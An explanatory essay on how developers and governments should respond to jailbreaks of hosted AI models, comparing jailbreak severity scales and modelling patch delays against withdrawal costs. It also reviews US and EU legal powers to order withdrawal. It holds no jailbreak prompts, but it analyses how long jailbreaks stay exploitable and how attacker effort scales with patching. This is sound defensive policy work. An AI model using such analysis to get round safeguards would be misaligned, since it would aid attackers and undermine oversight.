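In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads this as an admission that governments can no longer keep AI's hacking abilities away from malicious people. His title goes too far, because a delay of several months still gives defenders time to repair their systems.

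Once attackers can use a capable model whose weights are public, software makers will have to deliver security fixes faster than they do now. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model with public weights, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix as soon as it appears and work out the flaw it corrects. The model did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Patching a hosted model or restricting access to it wouldn't have prevented this. Mozilla could reduce the danger by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, which would protect them whichever model an attacker has.

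Ordinary security measures may also stop attacks that succeed in tests. AISI's simulated networks have no staff watching for intruders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. A company that monitors its network should be harder to attack, though AISI's results don't show by how much.

Biological defences take much longer to improve than software defences. A company can update a browser overnight, but developing a vaccine and giving it to everyone takes months at best. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models is therefore more important in biology than in cybersecurity, and experiments so far suggest that it is also easier.

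## How should a developer or government choose between patching and withdrawing?

When somebody reports a jailbreak of a hosted model, the developer can keep the model online while preparing a patch, or withdraw it until the patch is ready. In June 2026, Anthropic and US officials disagreed about which to do, partly because they had no common way to describe how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic and an industry body have since published scales for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The choice depends on severity, but also on how long the repair takes, what else attackers could use, and what honest users lose in the meantime.

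### Two scales for rating jailbreaks

Security teams rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic modelled its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale on that system and is developing the scale with other companies. These include Amazon, whose researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak. The draft, released in July 2026, has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical).

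Anthropic adds up scores on four criteria. Capability gain gets the top score of 4 if the results could do severe damage and either match an expert's or greatly speed up experts' work. Unreliable results score lower because the attacker may still need expertise, for example to tell which of ten flaws reported by a jailbroken model are real. Breadth is how many kinds of target or task the method works on, and a method that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.

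Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. Capability gain concerns skill at hacking instead. A prompt that anyone can paste into a chatbot, but whose results would help only a beginner at hacking, scores high for ease of weaponization and low for capability gain. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the method. A public method gets the maximum score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

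In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own framework for grading AI jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four very similar criteria in two groups, severity and likelihood. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

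| Criterion | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 (each scored 0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 if existing tools do as well, 4 for expert-level help that could do severe damage | 0 if existing tools do as well, 3 if the model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Breadth, or scope | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability | 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
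| Ease of weaponization, or deployment | Higher when an attack takes less effort and less skill with language models | 0 if a knowledgeable person has to steer it, 3 if a novice can start an automated attack |
| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | 0 for months of specialist work or a confidential method, full marks for a public one | 0 if it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure, 3 if anyone can look it up |
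| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The scales differ most in what earns the highest score for capability gain. Anthropic considers how much damage an attacker could do with the results, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. Taken literally, the Forum's rule could give 3 points to a jailbreak that removes every safeguard from a model only slightly better than existing tools, whereas Anthropic's rule would give it a low score.

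Both scales cover only cybersecurity, and neither sets a level at which a developer should withdraw its model. Kumari explains that the Forum wants to help companies identify the most serious jailbreaks and decide which to fix first.

Some organisations rate jailbreaks without considering capability gain. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 25% of a method's score on the share of AI companies whose models it works on, 15% on the share of models, 30% on the share of subjects, and 30% on the quality of the answers. The score is useful for deciding whom to warn, but it is a poor guide to whether a model should stay online, because a method that gets many chatbots to recite a textbook could score as high as one that gets them to write new exploits.

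### Why the same jailbreak can be critical or score zero

If a jailbreak has no capability gain, Anthropic stops scoring and rates it CJS-0, and the Forum has a similar rule. The other criteria describe how widely and how quickly an attacker could use the gain, so they don't matter if there is none. Without such a rule, a famous prompt that any novice could use for many kinds of attack would earn nine of the 12 points on the Forum's scale, even if free software could already do everything it offered. As an example of no gain, Tom's Hardware cites flooding a website with traffic until it fails, a service that attackers can already buy on the black market.

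*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of Anthropic's scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, gets CJS-0.

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows why a rating can fall from serious to zero. The flaw was in Log4j, a free logging program used in a huge number of business systems, and it became public in December 2021. An attacker who found it first could have broken into systems whose owners didn't know they needed a repair. Now that every scanner detects the flaw, Anthropic rates its discovery CJS-0, although the model does the same thing in both cases and nobody has patched anything.

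This moving baseline seems right for deciding whether to withdraw a model, since withdrawing it can't take away abilities that attackers get elsewhere. But a low rating doesn't mean the attacks are harmless. In the weeks after Log4Shell became public, attackers everywhere could search for the flaw while many companies had yet to install the patch. A jailbreak that helped attackers find it then would have rated low because it added little to the damage, even though the damage was enormous.

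The baseline also creates a problem when several companies have weak safeguards. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models that anyone can jailbreak. Each company can point to the other's model and rate its own jailbreak at zero, even though patching both models would take the ability away from attackers. A fixed standard avoids this problem. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announced a standard that lists attacks every leading model should withstand, whatever its competitors do.

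Baselines can also move in defenders' favour. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that a capability that is advanced today may later become routine defensive practice. Once it does, defenders will often have fixed the flaws it finds before an attacker looks for them.

After adding up the four scores, Anthropic's staff can raise the level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable method has turned up a critical new flaw in widely used software, if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another open one, or if no fix is likely soon. The four criteria describe what an attacker can do with the jailbreak today, but a jailbreak that stays open for two months gives attackers about 60 times as many days to use it as one that the developer patches tomorrow.

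Neither scale would have ended the dispute between officials and Anthropic over Fable 5, but the disagreement would have been about one criterion they could test, capability gain. According to Anthropic, Amazon's jailbreak produced nothing that other models couldn't, which makes it CJS-0. If the method could also draw out abilities that only Mythos 5 has, its capability gain might be as high as 4.

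### How repair time enters a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a way to estimate the harm that attackers might do before a patch arrives. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a chosen threshold. This one concerns a hypothetical AI assistant and novices who want to cause large-scale harm, have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spend more than two weeks on the attempt.

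Safeguards slow these people down. Suppose a novice sends *Q* requests a day to an unguarded model, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days in total, the same progress takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days. The developer estimates *E*(*r*) by paying skilled testers to attack the safeguards and recording how long they take. The expected damage per year is then:

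*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of succeeding within *t* days, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards reduce the damage because more people give up before they succeed. The developer calculates how much damage the model adds by subtracting the damage the same people would do without it.

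Patching affects *E*(*r*). The hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on jailbreaks that its classifiers have caught, that people have posted online, or that researchers have submitted for a reward. It also buys jailbreaks on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice to buy. After each patch, the attacker has to look for another jailbreak.

As a hypothetical example of how much the delay matters, suppose a project needs 180 answers, a novice can use three a day, and finding a universal jailbreak takes ten hours.

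| Time until each patch | Answers from each jailbreak | Jailbreaks needed | Hours spent searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never patched | 180 | 1 | 10 |
| 15 days | 45 | 4 | 40 |
| 1 day | 3 | 60 | 600 |

With daily patching, the project takes 60 times as much searching time, even though no jailbreak is harder to find than the last. The calculation optimistically assumes that the developer notices each jailbreak as soon as the attacker starts using it. Anthropic's patch for Fable 5 took more than two weeks, although the model was offline during that time, so attackers couldn't exploit the delay.

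Testers have to imitate the delay because they behave differently from real attackers. A tester wants as many answers as possible, so one who finds a universal jailbreak could ask all 180 questions that afternoon. The test would then record ten hours of searching, although a novice limited to three useful answers a day would need 600 hours. To prevent this, the hypothetical developer patches during the test every 24 hours or after every three successful answers, whichever comes first.

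This adjustment is only fair if the real service also patches every day. If patches actually take 15 days, the same test will record 600 hours when an attacker needs only 40, and the developer will think the model is much safer than it is. The limit of three useful answers a day is also a judgement about people who spend most of their time on other work, so it seems much less suitable for an AI agent that can act on each answer at once.

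The safety case also sets a deadline for withdrawal. The developer forecasts the risk a month ahead, and if the forecast exceeds the threshold, the developer has a month to bring the risk down by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. The researchers tested this grace period by simulating a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. With their example settings, the risk took three months to reach the threshold, because novices need time to turn answers into an attack. A developer could therefore spend a month trying to patch the jailbreak and still withdraw the model in time.

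The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't inspire more people to attempt an attack, though a widely reported one might. It also covers only slow projects. If a jailbreak lets somebody cause large-scale harm in a few days, a month is too long, and the paper leaves that case as an open problem. Many of the simulation's inputs are expert guesses, and the paper calls it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

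The developer in this safety case restricts access whenever the risk would otherwise cross the threshold, however much people need the model. A threshold suits harms that society wants to avoid almost regardless of what it must give up. For lesser harms, it makes more sense to compare the harm that withdrawing the model would prevent with the benefits people would lose.

### A worked example

Withdrawing a model until a patch is ready is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents, minus any harm that moves to other models, exceeds the benefit lost. The numbers in the following example are invented.

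Suppose a model gives its honest users $2 million a day more in benefits than the next best model. Withdrawing it would also cause a one-time loss of $10 million from interrupted projects. A jailbreak has just become known, and attackers need five days to learn and use it. After that, they will cause an expected $10 million of harm a day until the developer patches the model. If the developer withdraws the model, half of that harm will happen anyway, because some attackers will switch to another model.

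Withdrawing the model immediately prevents *H* × (*d* − 5) × (1 − *s*) million dollars of harm and costs 10 + 2*d* million dollars, where *d* is the number of days the patch takes (more than five), *H* is the daily harm in millions of dollars, and *s* is the share of that harm that moves elsewhere. The table shows how these amounts change with repair time, severity and substitution.

| Days until patch | Harm per day | Share that moves to other models | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Better choice |
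|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10m | 50% | $0 | $14m | Keep online |
| 10 | $10m | 50% | $25m | $30m | Keep online |
| 20 | $10m | 50% | $75m | $50m | Withdraw |
| 20 | $3m | 50% | $22.5m | $50m | Keep online |
| 20 | $10m | 80% | $30m | $50m | Keep online |
| 20 | $50m | 80% | $150m | $50m | Withdraw |

With the original figures, withdrawal becomes the better choice if the patch takes more than about 12 days, because after the fifth day each day of withdrawal prevents $5 million of harm and costs users $2 million. If 80% of the harm moves elsewhere, each day prevents only $2 million of harm, which is no more than users lose, so withdrawal is a mistake however long the patch takes.

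Whether attackers can switch to another model is therefore as important as severity, but it is hard to measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that security depends greatly on the weakest leading models an attacker can use, and FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on the two weakest it tested. But its tests didn't show that those models could do everything Fable 5 can. An attacker can easily switch models to write a phishing email but may have no alternative when looking for flaws that only the best model can find.

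The severity criteria roughly match the quantities in this example. Capability gain largely determines how much harm would move to other tools. Breadth and ease of weaponization affect the daily harm, and discoverability affects how soon it starts. The scales don't measure what users would lose, so two jailbreaks with the same rating can call for different responses.

Very different risks can also have the same average harm. An average of $10 million a day could come from steady fraud, or from a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of a catastrophe, such as an epidemic, that costs $1 trillion. A government might reasonably withdraw a model sooner to avoid the catastrophe, because it could compensate victims of fraud but couldn't undo an epidemic.

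The developer can wait before deciding. If the patch takes 20 days, withdrawing the model on day five instead of day zero prevents the same $75 million of harm and costs $40 million instead of $50 million. Waiting also avoids a needless withdrawal if the patch arrives early. In this example, the best plan is to withdraw the model on day five unless the patch is ready or about three days away. This plan fails if attackers had the jailbreak before the developer heard of it, since the harm may already have begun.

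Officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June, which would make sense if they thought an attack could come immediately. A deadline of several days would have allowed time to find out what the jailbreak could do. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the jailbreak unlocked abilities no other model had and would cause $50 million of harm a day, and a 90% chance that it added nothing. The expected harm beyond what other models already allowed would be $5 million a day, which is enough to justify withdrawing the model during a 20-day repair. A test within the first five days would probably have shown either that withdrawal was unnecessary or that it was far more urgent than the $5 million average would imply.

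A milder restriction can also be better than either choice. Suppose the developer sends every cybersecurity request to a weaker model for 20 days, which costs $300,000 a day, or $6 million in total, and causes no loss from interrupted projects. If this prevents 90% of the harm that a full withdrawal would, the net gain is $61.5 million, compared with $25 million for withdrawing the whole model immediately. The restriction works only if attackers can't easily disguise a cybersecurity request as something else, so the developer would need to test that too.

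### Who can order a withdrawal

A developer can withdraw its own model at any time, but it bears much of the commercial loss from withdrawing and little of the harm to outsiders from leaving the model online. Without outside pressure, it may keep a dangerous model online for too long. Officials have an incentive to withdraw models too readily, because the public will blame them for an attack but probably won't notice what users lost during an unnecessary withdrawal.

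The US government's power to order a withdrawal is uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis for the June order. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent these "is informed" letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The order to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreign national.

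A method for finding software flaws doesn't obviously fall under a rule about weapons of mass destruction. Newspapers later reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence services, so the department may have relied on a different rule. It is also debatable whether letting foreigners use a model counts as exporting it, since they receive only its answers and the weights stay on the company's computers. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, which left these questions open.

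Secrecy made the order harder to assess. Just Security noted that the government had published neither the order nor its legal basis, and that outsiders did not know why it had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected a grudge because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. Just Security recommended that the Commerce Department publish guidance on the threat, how to remove it, and whether other models might face the same treatment. It also said that without broader AI safety rules, the department may have no option but to issue private orders to one company at a time.

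Export controls are also badly suited to jailbreaks. They restrict people by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone intends to misuse a model. A company that could check its users' nationality could obey the order and still serve Americans who intend to misuse its model.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework under which companies give officials access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It disclaims any licensing requirement and gives the government no power to order a withdrawal. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this is a licensing system in practice. Within weeks of the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.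 Companies that have seen this may treat a voluntary request as an instruction.

One forced withdrawal and one request are limited evidence of a system, and the government could answer that it intervened only over models with unusual cyber abilities. Comparing the current arrangement to licensing also makes it sound somewhat better than it is. A licensing law would normally set out what companies have to prove, how long a decision takes and how they can appeal. Companies now face some of the delay that comes with licensing but have few of those protections. But formal licensing could take months, and a large company can handle the paperwork much more easily than a new competitor can.

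Article 93 of the EU's AI Act explicitly lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the market availability of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. A provider that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, so the Commission couldn't have used them against Fable 5 in June.

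Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The June episode ended similarly, with a patch and commitments from Anthropic, but the AI Act sets out the procedure in advance and EU courts can review a fine. The procedure may be too slow for a jailbreak that could cause harm within days. A recall would also do little about an open-weight model.

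### Proposals for the next jailbreak

On 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA) jointly run a standing process for jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test it on other companies' models, assess its severity, share the results within the government, and decide what they could safely tell the public. They would also meet AI companies every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

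The process would produce much of the evidence that was missing in June. Testing variations of a jailbreak would show how broadly it works, and testing other companies' models would show how much of the harm would move to them. Government testers would also have less reason than the developer to find that a jailbreak was harmless.

CNAS would rate severity on four criteria. Three resemble those on the industry scales: how many subjects the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The fourth is depth, or whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Depth matters a great deal in cybersecurity, where an attack can take dozens of steps and a jailbreak that fails after the first answer may be nearly useless.

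As the risk increased, the government's response could escalate from a patch to broader changes to the safeguards, then identity checks, and finally the end of public access. CNAS also suggests helping the likely targets defend themselves, which would reduce harm whichever model an attacker used. But the proposal doesn't specify what level of risk would justify each response, so officials and a developer could agree on every rating and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model. It also doesn't give the government legal power to impose a response.

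The NSA's role is also open to objection. The agency breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so it might prefer to leave some jailbreaks unpatched. Companies might also be reluctant to confide in it because it reportedly pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Giving officials a say over public disclosure could keep a dangerous method from spreading, but it could also delay warnings to other companies or silence a researcher whose findings embarrass someone. It wouldn't stop someone from posting a jailbreak anonymously from abroad.

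The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement under which signatories privately tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This lets a company warn a competitor about a jailbreak without publishing it. Companies that haven't signed aren't bound to share anything, and the agreement doesn't determine when a model should go offline.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls for better arrangements for people who discover jailbreaks, and reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in attacks. A developer that learns of a jailbreak late has less time to patch it before harm begins, so withdrawal is more likely to be the better choice.
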